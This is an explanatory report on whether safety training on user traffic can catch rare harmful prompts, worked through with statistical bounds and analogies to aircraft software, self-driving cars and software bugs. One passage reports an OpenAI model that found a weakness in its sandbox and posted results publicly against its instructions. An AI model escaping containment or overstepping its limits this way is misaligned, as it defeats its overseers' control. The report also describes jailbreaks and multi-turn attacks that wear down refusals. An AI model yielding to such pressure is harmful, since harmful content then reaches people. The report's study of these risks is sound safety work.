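# How well safety training on user traffic covers rare harmful prompts

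## What it means for safety training to cover user prompts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to produce text from a very large amount of writing. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model what to refuse and how to handle sensitive but allowed requests. Some of the data for safety training comes from user traffic, the prompts and conversations a deployed model receives from its users. Developers search this traffic for conversations in which the model behaved badly and train it not to repeat that behavior.

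There is decent evidence that safety training on user traffic works for common problems. Its effect on harmful prompts that almost nobody types is much less clear, and depends partly on what counts as harmful. In this report, a failure is a response that is harmful or misaligned under the developer's own rules. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* distinguishes misuse, where people apply AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, from misalignment, where the system's behaviour departs from relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. A model would fail by giving a stranger weapon instructions, or by falsely telling a user that it had run a web search. Since each developer writes its own rules, the same response can be a failure at one company and acceptable at another.

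### From a prompt to a correction

Developers study only part of what users type. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it uses consumer chats if the user has allowed it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve how it detects violations of its rules and enforces them. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to Claude for Work or the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Similarly, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations from users who permit such use, and their main experiments excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and anything with a file attached. Such a sample could miss a common failure if it occurs mainly when businesses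 give the model documents.

The next step is screening, because nobody can read all the user traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations while conversations are under way. They have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments).

Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when it screens for something rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all the others (these error rates are invented for illustration). In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false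 alarms, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases, and the missed cases would never be used to correct the model. Someone also has to judge the model's answers in the real cases that are caught, because a failure there would matter but most of the answers aren't failures.

Judging the responses is the labelling step. In the mental health work, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and brought in more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal responses and rated the model's actual ones. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts differ somewhat on what counts as a failure.

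The developer then changes the model. OpenAI did this by post-training, which is further training after the main run. Other options Anthropic mentions are updating the reward model, which scores answers during training, and editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. Editing the system prompt changes the model's behaviour but not the model itself.

Safety training can teach a model responses other than a flat refusal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a method called safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for example by giving a general answer and leaving out dangerous detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) tested the method on a sample of real ChatGPT prompts related to safety. A GPT-5 model trained this way scored higher on safety than the older o3 model,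 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (where the same information serves harmless and harmful purposes) and by 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the method.

Finally, the developer releases the new model and measures again as new prompts come in. OpenAI estimated that its update cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent traffic. On a test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI warns that error rates on tests like this don't represent average traffic, because it picks examples that are likely to go wrong.

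The warning applies to any failure rate. A failure rate is the probability that a prompt drawn from a particular source leads to a failure, so it means very little unless the source is stated. The updated model's failure rate was 8% on the hard test, but it is surely far lower across everything people send to ChatGPT.

### The case for learning from traffic

OpenAI has defended this way of working for years. *Our approach to AI safety*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, said that laboratory testing can't predict every way people will use or abuse the technology, so learning from real-world use is critical. OpenAI later called this principle iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, watching what happens, and using what it learns to make the next system safer.

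A stronger version of the claim is that after enough rounds of correction on real traffic, a model should have few unexpected failures left. The argument is that hundreds of millions of users will try things that no employee writing test prompts would think of. Users also make much the same requests over and over, so a big enough log should contain nearly everything that people ask regularly. Correcting the model's response to a logged prompt usually fixes its responses to closely related prompts too.

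Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations through new models. They argue that using representative traffic largely reduces coverage to two more manageable problems, collecting enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to spot what went wrong in them. They would expect to approach full coverage with infinite data, but they add that in practice the method finds only failures that occur on the conversations it replays.

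A recent case at OpenAI supports the claim but also shows a difficulty with it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI first released only to some of its own staff. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the open internet. It then submitted its results to a public code repository, as the benchmark's general instructions directed. The existing tests had not captured behaviour like this. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention.

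Real use revealed a problem that testing had missed, and OpenAI acted on it. But OpenAI added the monitor and the training together, so it is hard to tell how much the training achieved, and several weeks of limited use is a short trial. OpenAI also could not train the model against escaping its sandbox until an escape had happened.

The claim depends heavily on the assumption that future prompts will resemble past ones. In its strict form, this assumption is that prompts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes separately from one unchanging distribution. Rolls of a single die are i.i.d., since no roll affects the next and the die stays the same. Daily temperatures in July are not a good i.i.d. sample of the year's weather, because a hot day tends to follow a hot day and you can't learn about January from July readings, however many you have.

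Messages within a conversation depend on earlier ones, and the mix of user prompts can change over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the possible causes of such changes. The standard guarantees about random samples assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, though how much this matters in practice is a separate question.

### How often, how many, and how hard to find

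When people say that a model has become safer, they may mean that it fails less often on an ordinary prompt, that it produces fewer failures across a whole deployment, or that a person needs more effort to find a failure on purpose. The number of failures across a deployment is, on average, the failure rate multiplied by the number of prompts.

The number of failures can rise even when the failure rate falls. If a developer cuts its failure rate by 65% and its traffic then triples, users see 5% more failures than before (0.35 × 3 = 1.05).

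The effort needed to find a failure can differ from both of the others. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to make a safety-trained model do what it was trained to refuse. Its writer can try more than one prompt and doesn't draw them at random from other users' prompts. An adaptive attacker chooses each new prompt based on how the model answered the previous ones.

An imaginary model receives one billion prompts a day and has two weaknesses. It gives out forbidden instructions when the request comes inside a bedtime story or switches between two particular languages in mid-sentence. The bedtime-story requests make up one prompt in 10,000, and the language-switching requests make up one in 100 million. The prompts that trigger each weakness form a failure class, which means that the model fails on them for the same reason and that one correction would fix them all. The model fails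 about 100,010 times a day.

The developer finds many story failures in its logs, trains on them, and removes that class completely. The language trick appears too rarely for anyone to notice. Suppose someone who wants the instructions has a list of 200 disguises, including the two that worked before this training, and tries them in random order.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
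|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for an ordinary prompt | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Failures per day | about 100,010 | 10 |
| Average number of tries until the attacker succeeds | 67 | about 100 |

The failure rate has fallen by a factor of ten thousand, but the attacker has only 50% more work, still perhaps an afternoon in total. An adaptive attacker would probably need fewer tries, because they could use the model's answers to choose what to try next. The example was constructed to give this result. If training on the story cases had taught the model to recognise the forbidden request under any disguise, the language trick would have stopped working too. Experiments are needed to find out whether real corrections generalise that far.

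Persistence after a refusal does seem to work in real conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models that had first refused a harmful request and then faced an adversarial user who kept the conversation going. All of the models became substantially more likely to comply. When the user's messages became less openly harmful, as judged by Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, the models' caution did not recover to a matching degree. The study attributes this to earlier requests and partial concessions, which stay in the conversation and influence what the model writes next. A developer that screened its logs one user message at a time could easily miss such failures.

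### Thousands of tests, billions of messages

Rare failures are hard to study largely because tests use far fewer prompts than deployed models receive. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 29,000 messages a second, from over 700 million weekly users. The service has since grown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

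OpenAI's mental health test contains as many messages as ChatGPT would receive in about a thirtieth of a second at its mid-2025 pace, counting one message per test conversation. OpenAI also replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, which equals between three and four seconds of traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarises work by Williams and colleagues, describes the largest replay, of about 1.3 million conversations, or 45 seconds of traffic. The method, deployment simulation, runs logged conversations through a new model to estimate its failure rates before release.

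OpenAI says it doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages, and that a run of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, though, a failure on one message in 200,000 happens 12,500 times a day, and a failure on one in ten million happens 250 times. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* makes the same point about jailbreak techniques, which might fail thousands of times in an evaluation and then work after a million attempts in the real world.

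After release the developer is in a better position, because its classifiers can run on the traffic itself. A failure that happens 250 times a day could provide 250 examples a day to learn from, far more than any replay would, though all of them would already have reached a user. They would be hard to find, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would raise about 25 million false alarms a day at that volume. Some of the 250 would also come from accounts whose conversations the developer doesn't train on.

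## What a clean sample of prompts proves

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on n prompts drawn independently from the traffic it will receive, collects one answer to each, and finds no failures, which is the best possible result. The failure rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the prompts that cause failures. The developer can only rule out failure rates so high that the sample would almost certainly have contained a failure.

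### The zero-failure bound

Call the failure rate p. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and because the draws are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any failure rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible is then the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

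p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n prompts produces no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean prompts therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%. At 95%, a single failure in the sample would raise it to about 4.7. OpenAI's largest deployment simulation had about 1.3 million conversations, which would have given a 95% bound of roughly 1 in 430,000 if all of them had been clean.

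Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a sample of this size would come out clean at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the bound. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the developer would have to state numerically what it believed about the failure rate before the test.

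Sampling often misses failures somewhat rarer than the bound. If a model fails on one prompt in n, a sample of n prompts contains no failures 37% of the time. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) say that plain sampling is bad at detecting probabilities below 1/n, and they study other ways to estimate them.

The n in the formula is the number of independent prompts, which may be far smaller than the number of messages in a log. Suppose a million messages came from 100,000 conversations of ten messages each, and the messages in a conversation always passed or failed together. The sample would be equivalent to only 100,000 independent draws, and the bound would be ten times weaker. Repeating the same prompts doesn't solve this. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected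 many answers to each of about 90 safety prompts and treated every answer as a separate trial. This revealed differences between models that had looked similar on a few answers per prompt, but Broadwater warns that correlated answers would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

### From a rate to a count

Multiplying the bound by the volume of traffic turns it into a number of failures. The last column uses ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day.

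| Clean prompts in the sample | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in the next billion prompts, at the bound | Expected failures per day, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 3 in a thousand | 3 million | 7.5 million |
| One million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| One billion | 3 in a billion | 3 | 7.5 |

After a million clean prompts, the developer still can't rule out about 3,000 failures in the next billion. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. Whether 3,000 is tolerable depends on the kind of failure. Most people would much sooner accept 3,000 false claims to have run a web search than 3,000 sets of working weapon instructions.

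To show that it should expect less than one failure in a deployment of N prompts, the developer needs a clean sample of more than 3N prompts, because the bound allows 3N/n expected failures. A deployment of a billion prompts therefore requires more than three billion clean test prompts. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in N would produce, on average, less than one failure in any sample smaller than N, so a clean result from such a sample is unsurprising even if the model isn't good enough. The developer could use a smaller sample by accepting less confidence, but even at 63% confidence the sample would have to be as large as the deployment. Under the original bound, keeping the chance of any failure below 5% would require a sample nearly sixty times the size of the deployment.

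A model already in use builds up samples this large. At the mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT traffic comes to 75 billion messages a month. If all of them were independent and clean, the bound would allow only about one failure every ten days. But applying the bound would require knowing that all 75 billion answers were clean.

### When the grader misses failures

The calculation so far assumes that the grader, whether a person or a classifier, recognises every failure in the sample. Suppose instead that it catches a fraction s of them, and that people check each flag and discard the false alarms. A prompt now leads to a caught failure with probability sp. The chance of catching nothing in n prompts is (1 − sp)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

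p ≈ 3/(sn)

A grader that catches half of all failures (s = 0.5) doubles the bound to 6/n. A million apparently clean prompts are then compatible with about 6,000 failures in the next billion, and the developer would need two million prompts to get back to the original bound.

Missing half the events is plausible even when they are as conspicuous as car crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on testing self-driving cars, lists 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, and an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included.

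The developer can estimate s by giving the grader known failures and counting how many it catches. If it catches 20 out of 20, the same reasoning as before gives s^20 = 0.05, or s = 0.86, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 86% of failures like those. The bound rises only slightly, to 3.5/n, but combining two 95% claims guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

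The qualifier "failures like those" is a weak point because the developer can test the grader only on kinds of failure it already has examples of or can invent. If a model falsely claims to have run a web search, a grader that sees only the text of the conversation may have no way to tell. For that kind of failure, s would be close to zero and no number of prompts would give a useful bound, although a larger sample does make up for a grader that misses failures at random.

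### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago with software that controls aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

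Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails about once every ten billion hours on average. A tester running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

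Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a system that operates seldom but runs quickly in tests. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. Chatbots are in some ways closer to this case than aircraft are, because a developer can run many copies at once, but running many copies also increases the volume of real use. Butler and Finelli also point out that the tester has to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. For a chatbot, checking the answers may well be a larger obstacle than running the tests.

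Testing safeguards separately reduces the sample a developer needs only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to one harmful request in 10,000, and a classifier misses one forbidden answer in 10,000. If the two fail independently, only one harmful request in 100 million gets through, and the developer could establish this with fairly small tests. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in aircraft software, where separate teams write versions of a program and the system takes a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen because some inputs are hard for everyone. A strangely disguised request that confuses a model could easily confuse its classifier too. Without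 independence, the developer has to measure how often both fail together, which takes the same enormous sample as before.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

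Any deaths during the test would make it much longer. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on judging the performance of machine-learning components, still calls demonstrations based on mileage alone impractical for rare catastrophic events.

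Littlewood and Strigini discuss designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be this reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### What earlier evidence can add

All these figures come from testing alone, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an engineer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, then after any failure-free period the chance of another equally long one is only 50%. By the same formula, a million clean prompts would give about one chance in 1,000 that the next billion are all clean.

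To draw a stronger conclusion from the same test, the engineer has to start with more confidence in the program. For example, suppose the engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. The engineer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only about four percentage points.

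Zhao and colleagues reply that strong prior evidence sometimes exists and that engineers can use it without fooling themselves. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify all those probabilities, and when a test finds no failures, the invented ones can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target. It then takes the least favourable conclusion from all the sets of probabilities that fit that statement.

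For a clean test, the worst case is fairly simple. If the system met its target, assume it only just did, with a failure rate of exactly ε. If it didn't, assume its failure rate is barely above p, the rate the developer wants to rule out, since anything worse would be easier to detect. With a prior confidence of θ that the system met its target, n clean prompts give a confidence of at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

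that the failure rate is no higher than p. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence in a failure rate of one in a million or less, and its target was one in 100 million. If it starts out 90% confident that it met the target, it needs about 755,000 clean prompts instead of the three million that the simple bound requires. If it starts at 50% it needs about three million after all, and at 10% it needs 5.2 million. (The comparison is a rough one, since the two methods mean different things by confidence.)

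Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems as a source, such as one that stops the car. These might not need machine learning, and engineers could check them by conventional methods. There is less evidence of this kind for a chatbot, because many of its safeguards are themselves language models.

The developer could also use a good track record as evidence. Under a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, if ten earlier products of the same process all met their target, an engineer with no other information should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance (about 92%) of doing so. But the developer would have to know that ten earlier models had failure rates below one in 100 million, which is the kind of claim that is hard to test, and assume that the new model resembles them.

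Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a driving system failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that an engineer who tries to use such logs conservatively can still make dangerously optimistic claims. They also assume that someone has graded every outcome correctly.

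A developer can make a more modest claim, about only the near future. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages and uses the safe operation so far to justify the next stage. The simple 3/n bound can illustrate how fast the stages could grow. After n clean prompts, a developer can say with 95% confidence that it expects at most one failure in the next n/3. If each stage added a third more prompts and none failed, the total would grow from one million to about a billion in 24 stages. The count would restart whenever the developer retrained the model, because the earlier prompts tested the old one.

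## How much risk remains after every observed failure is corrected

The rule of three applies to a model that doesn't change during the test. A developer that trains on its traffic keeps changing the model, and if the corrections work, the failure rate falls as the log grows. How fast it falls depends on how common each class of failure is, because common classes show up in the log sooner than rare ones.

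The remaining risk is easiest to calculate for an ideal developer. This developer receives independent prompts from an unchanging distribution, and its grader catches every failure. As soon as one failure from a class appears in the log, the developer fixes the whole class without breaking anything else. Real developers fall short of this ideal in several ways.

### The expected remaining failure rate

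Let p_i be the frequency of failure class i, meaning the share of prompts that fall in it. As in the zero-failure bound, all n prompts in the log miss the class with probability (1 − p_i)^n. If they all miss it, the class survives and goes on adding p_i to the failure rate. Otherwise the developer repairs it and it adds nothing. The expected failure rate after n prompts is therefore the sum

R(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

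Statisticians call this the expected missing mass, where the missing mass is the share of future traffic in failure classes the developer hasn't yet observed. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) gives the same formula for sampling from any large collection, such as the fish in a pond. The missing mass always shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but how fast it shrinks depends on how common each class is.

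Common classes add little to the sum because the developer has almost certainly found them. Very rare classes add little because they hardly ever cause a failure. After a million prompts, most of the danger per class comes from frequencies near one in a million:

| Frequency of the class | Chance that it survives a million prompts | Expected contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
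| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 1 in 101 million |

The contribution p(1 − p)^n is greatest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it comes to just under 1/(en), with e about 2.718. No class can contribute more than that, so K classes can't leave an expected failure rate above

R(n) ≤ K/(en)

With 1,000 classes and a million prompts, the limit is about 1 in 2,700. It holds however often each class occurs, but calculating it requires knowing K, the number of classes, and nobody has a list of all the ways a language model can fail. A developer could avoid needing K by testing the repaired model on a fresh sample and applying the rule of three, but this would require a second round of grading.

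### Counting the failures that appear once

The Good-Turing method can also estimate the missing mass from the original log, without knowing K. The estimate is the number of classes that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by n. It came from Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Researchers use it in ecology, linguistics and archaeology, according to *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021).

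A class appears exactly once if one of the n prompts falls in it and the other n − 1 miss it, which has probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Summing over all classes and dividing by n gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), the expected missing mass after n − 1 prompts. One more prompt barely changes this value, so the expected number of classes seen exactly once, divided by n, is close to the expected missing mass after n prompts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper on why language models make things up, also relies on this approximation.

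Less formally, if a given failure in the log had arrived last, it would have been new to the developer only when no other failure in the log belonged to its class. The number of classes that appear once therefore measures how often the latest prompt still reveals a new class of failure.

To compute the estimate, the developer takes n prompts that one version of the model answered, has the grader mark the failures, sorts the failures into classes, and divides the number of classes with a single member by n. For example, a log of 10 million prompts might contain 1,000 failures in 44 classes, 22 of them with a single member. The failure rate before repairs is 1 in 10,000. If the developer repairs all 44 classes, the estimated rate falls to 22 in 10 million, or about 1 in 450,000. Training on this log would remove nearly 98% of the failures, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, 5,500 failures a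 day would remain.

All the prompts have to go through the same version of the model, because a class of failure can't appear again once the developer repairs it. If the developer repaired each class as soon as it appeared, every class in the log would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be the average failure rate over the whole period, which is higher than the current rate. The developer could avoid this by keeping the old version and replaying new prompts through it.

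If the grader catches only a fraction s of failures at random, the developer has to divide the estimate by s, as with the rule of three.

The estimate is also fairly noisy because 22 is a small count. If it varies as counts of rare independent events usually do, the 95% range is about 14 to 33, which puts the remaining failure rate between 1 in 720,000 and 1 in 300,000. Guarantees that hold for every possible set of frequencies are much weaker. Berend and Kontorovich give a bound on how far the missing mass can differ from its expected value. For 10 million prompts and 95% confidence, the bound allows a deviation of about 1 in 1,650, nearly 300 times the estimate.

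*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator's percentage error shrinks to zero for every distribution as the log grows. To guarantee that the error does shrink to zero, the developer has to assume something about how the frequencies fall off.

How the developer sorts the failures into classes can affect the estimate even more. Treating all 1,000 failures as separate classes would give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, as if the training had achieved nothing, while putting them all in one class called "unsafe answers" would give zero. Two failures belong in the same class if one correction would fix both, but the developer may have to make the correction to find out.

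### A thousand equally rare failures

If a model has 1,000 failure classes, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million, its initial failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Prompts logged | Classes found and repaired | Classes remaining | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95 | 905 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10 million | 632 | 368 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 30 million | 950 | 50 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 100 million | almost all | 0.05 on average | 1 in 220 million |

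After the first million prompts, the developer has found and fixed 95 problems, but the failure rate has fallen by less than 10%. After 30 million, the failure rate is a twentieth of what it was at the start, but about 50 problems remain, and an attacker needs only one of them. After 100 million, there is a 95% chance that none are left.

In mid-2025, ChatGPT received 100 million messages in just under an hour, so a developer that could screen all of them would find these classes quickly. If each class instead made up one in ten billion messages, the same clean-up would require 100 billion messages, or 40 days of traffic. A developer that could use only 1% of the messages would then need about 11 years.

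### When there is always a rarer failure

Real failure classes are unlikely to be equally frequent. A more plausible pattern has a few common classes followed by a long tail of rarer ones. One simple version is a power law, in which the i-th most frequent class has frequency

p_i = c × i^(−a)

for some constants c and a. With a = 2, the second class is a quarter as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as frequent. The exponent a must be above 1, since otherwise the frequencies of an endless list of classes would add up to infinity.

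After n prompts, the developer has probably found most classes with frequencies above 1/n and missed most of those below. The boundary lies where c × i^(−a) = 1/n, at class number (cn)^(1/a). Adding up the frequencies of the classes beyond it gives a remaining failure rate proportional to

n^(−(1 − 1/a))

At a = 2 this is one over the square root of n, so a hundred times more traffic cuts the risk only tenfold. If a is closer to 1, the returns are much worse:

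| Exponent a | Cut in the failure rate from 100 times more traffic | Extra traffic needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22-fold | 32 times |
| 2 | 10-fold | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 2.2-fold | 1 million times |

A model with a = 2 and the same starting failure rate of 1 in 10,000 improves quickly at first. After a million prompts, the developer has found about 13 classes and the rate has fallen to 1 in 145,000, whereas the model with equally rare classes had hardly improved by then. After 100 million prompts, the rate is about 1 in 1.4 million. After ten billion, or four days of ChatGPT traffic, the developer has found nearly 1,400 classes and the rate is 1 in 14 million, or about 170 failures a day at that traffic. Extrapolating from the first million prompts would greatly overestimate the improvement over the next ten billion.

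The developer can learn something about a from its own log. The chance that the next prompt reveals a new class is the missing mass, and under a power law the number of classes found grows as n^(1/a). In a long log, about 1/a of the classes found therefore appear exactly once. In the log of 10 million prompts, 22 of the 44 classes found appear once, which suggests a = 2. The Good-Turing estimate also works well for heavy tails like this. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a result by Ohannessian and Dahleh that its percentage error shrinks to zero as the log grows.

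### What happened with software bugs

Programmers have long repaired software in the same way, by waiting for failures and fixing the causes. The best-known data come from a 1984 paper by Edward Adams on the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. IBM charged by machine usage, so the paper is one of the few studies of faults that also record how much people used the software (Jones 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of usage as well as a list of reported bugs.

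Adams found that some errors caused failures about ten thousand times as often as others. *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (Linger, 1993) says the worst errors affected some user every few hours, while the rarest might appear only after decades of use. Linger also cites Cobb and Mills, who found that fewer than 3% of errors caused nearly two-thirds of the reported failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a relatively small number of frequent defects, which users encountered early in the software's life.

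Linger recommends testing software on inputs in the proportions that users will send, since such tests tend to find the most frequent errors first. Linger reports that this is more than 20 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as testing that tries to exercise every part of the code. This is good evidence for learning from real use, but such tests also tend to find the rarest errors last.

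A single bug's chance of surviving t random tests falls exponentially, as e^(−Et), where E is the share of tests that trigger it. But in large programs, the overall failure rate falls only as k/t, for some constant k. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains how both can be true. Part of the argument is that if each failure leads to the repair of a bug, a program that starts with N bugs can't fail more than N times. Since its failure rate keeps falling, the rate after t tests can't be above N/t. The limit of K/(en) for failure classes is a slightly tighter version of this bound.

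Brady and colleagues argue that the failure rate of large programs stays close to k/t over a wide range of testing. This happens when each tenfold band of failure frequency contains about the same number of bugs. For example, about as many bugs cause a failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 runs as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ten times more testing removes the bugs in roughly one band, leaving the next band, which has about as many bugs but causes a tenth as many failures.

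Under this pattern, a hundred times more traffic cuts the failure rate a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for a power law with a = 2. Adams's data seem to contain both patterns. Brady and colleagues report that the number of bugs per unit of frequency was proportional to frequency to the power −1.5 among the more frequent bugs, as expected for a = 2, and to the power −1 among the rarer ones, as expected for k/t. If language models resembled IBM's operating systems, the returns to more traffic might improve somewhat once the most common failures were gone.

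A developer could check this in its own log by counting the classes that appear exactly once. When the log grows a hundredfold, that count should grow tenfold if a = 2 and stay about level under k/t. It should fall towards zero if the model has a limited number of classes with similar frequencies and the log is long enough to find nearly all of them.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured more directly how much computing power it takes to find bugs by fuzzing, which means giving a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. They ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and studied how many more bugs extra machines would find in the same period. Finding linearly more bugs required exponentially more machines. In their illustration, each new bug found in 24 hours might require twice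 as many machines as the one before.

Rediscovering the same bugs was much easier. With 512 machines, the fuzzers would find in under a minute the crashes that one machine took almost six hours to find. Böhme and Falk calculated this by dividing the timings from their existing runs by the number of machines, without running 512 machines, so the faster rediscovery follows from their assumption that machines share work perfectly. The result about new bugs is more informative because it depends on when the bugs turned up in the runs. Even so, they counted vulnerabilities on a benchmark of 25 programs with at least one known vulnerability each, and progress across these programs may differ from progress within one very large system.

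If the chance of finding a new bug on the next test is k/t, the total found grows as k × ln(t), which adds a constant number of bugs, about 0.7k, each time the testing doubles. Successive new bugs take more tests to find because they occur less often in use. A developer that has almost stopped finding new failures therefore has good evidence of a low failure rate on its traffic, but little evidence that few failure classes remain.

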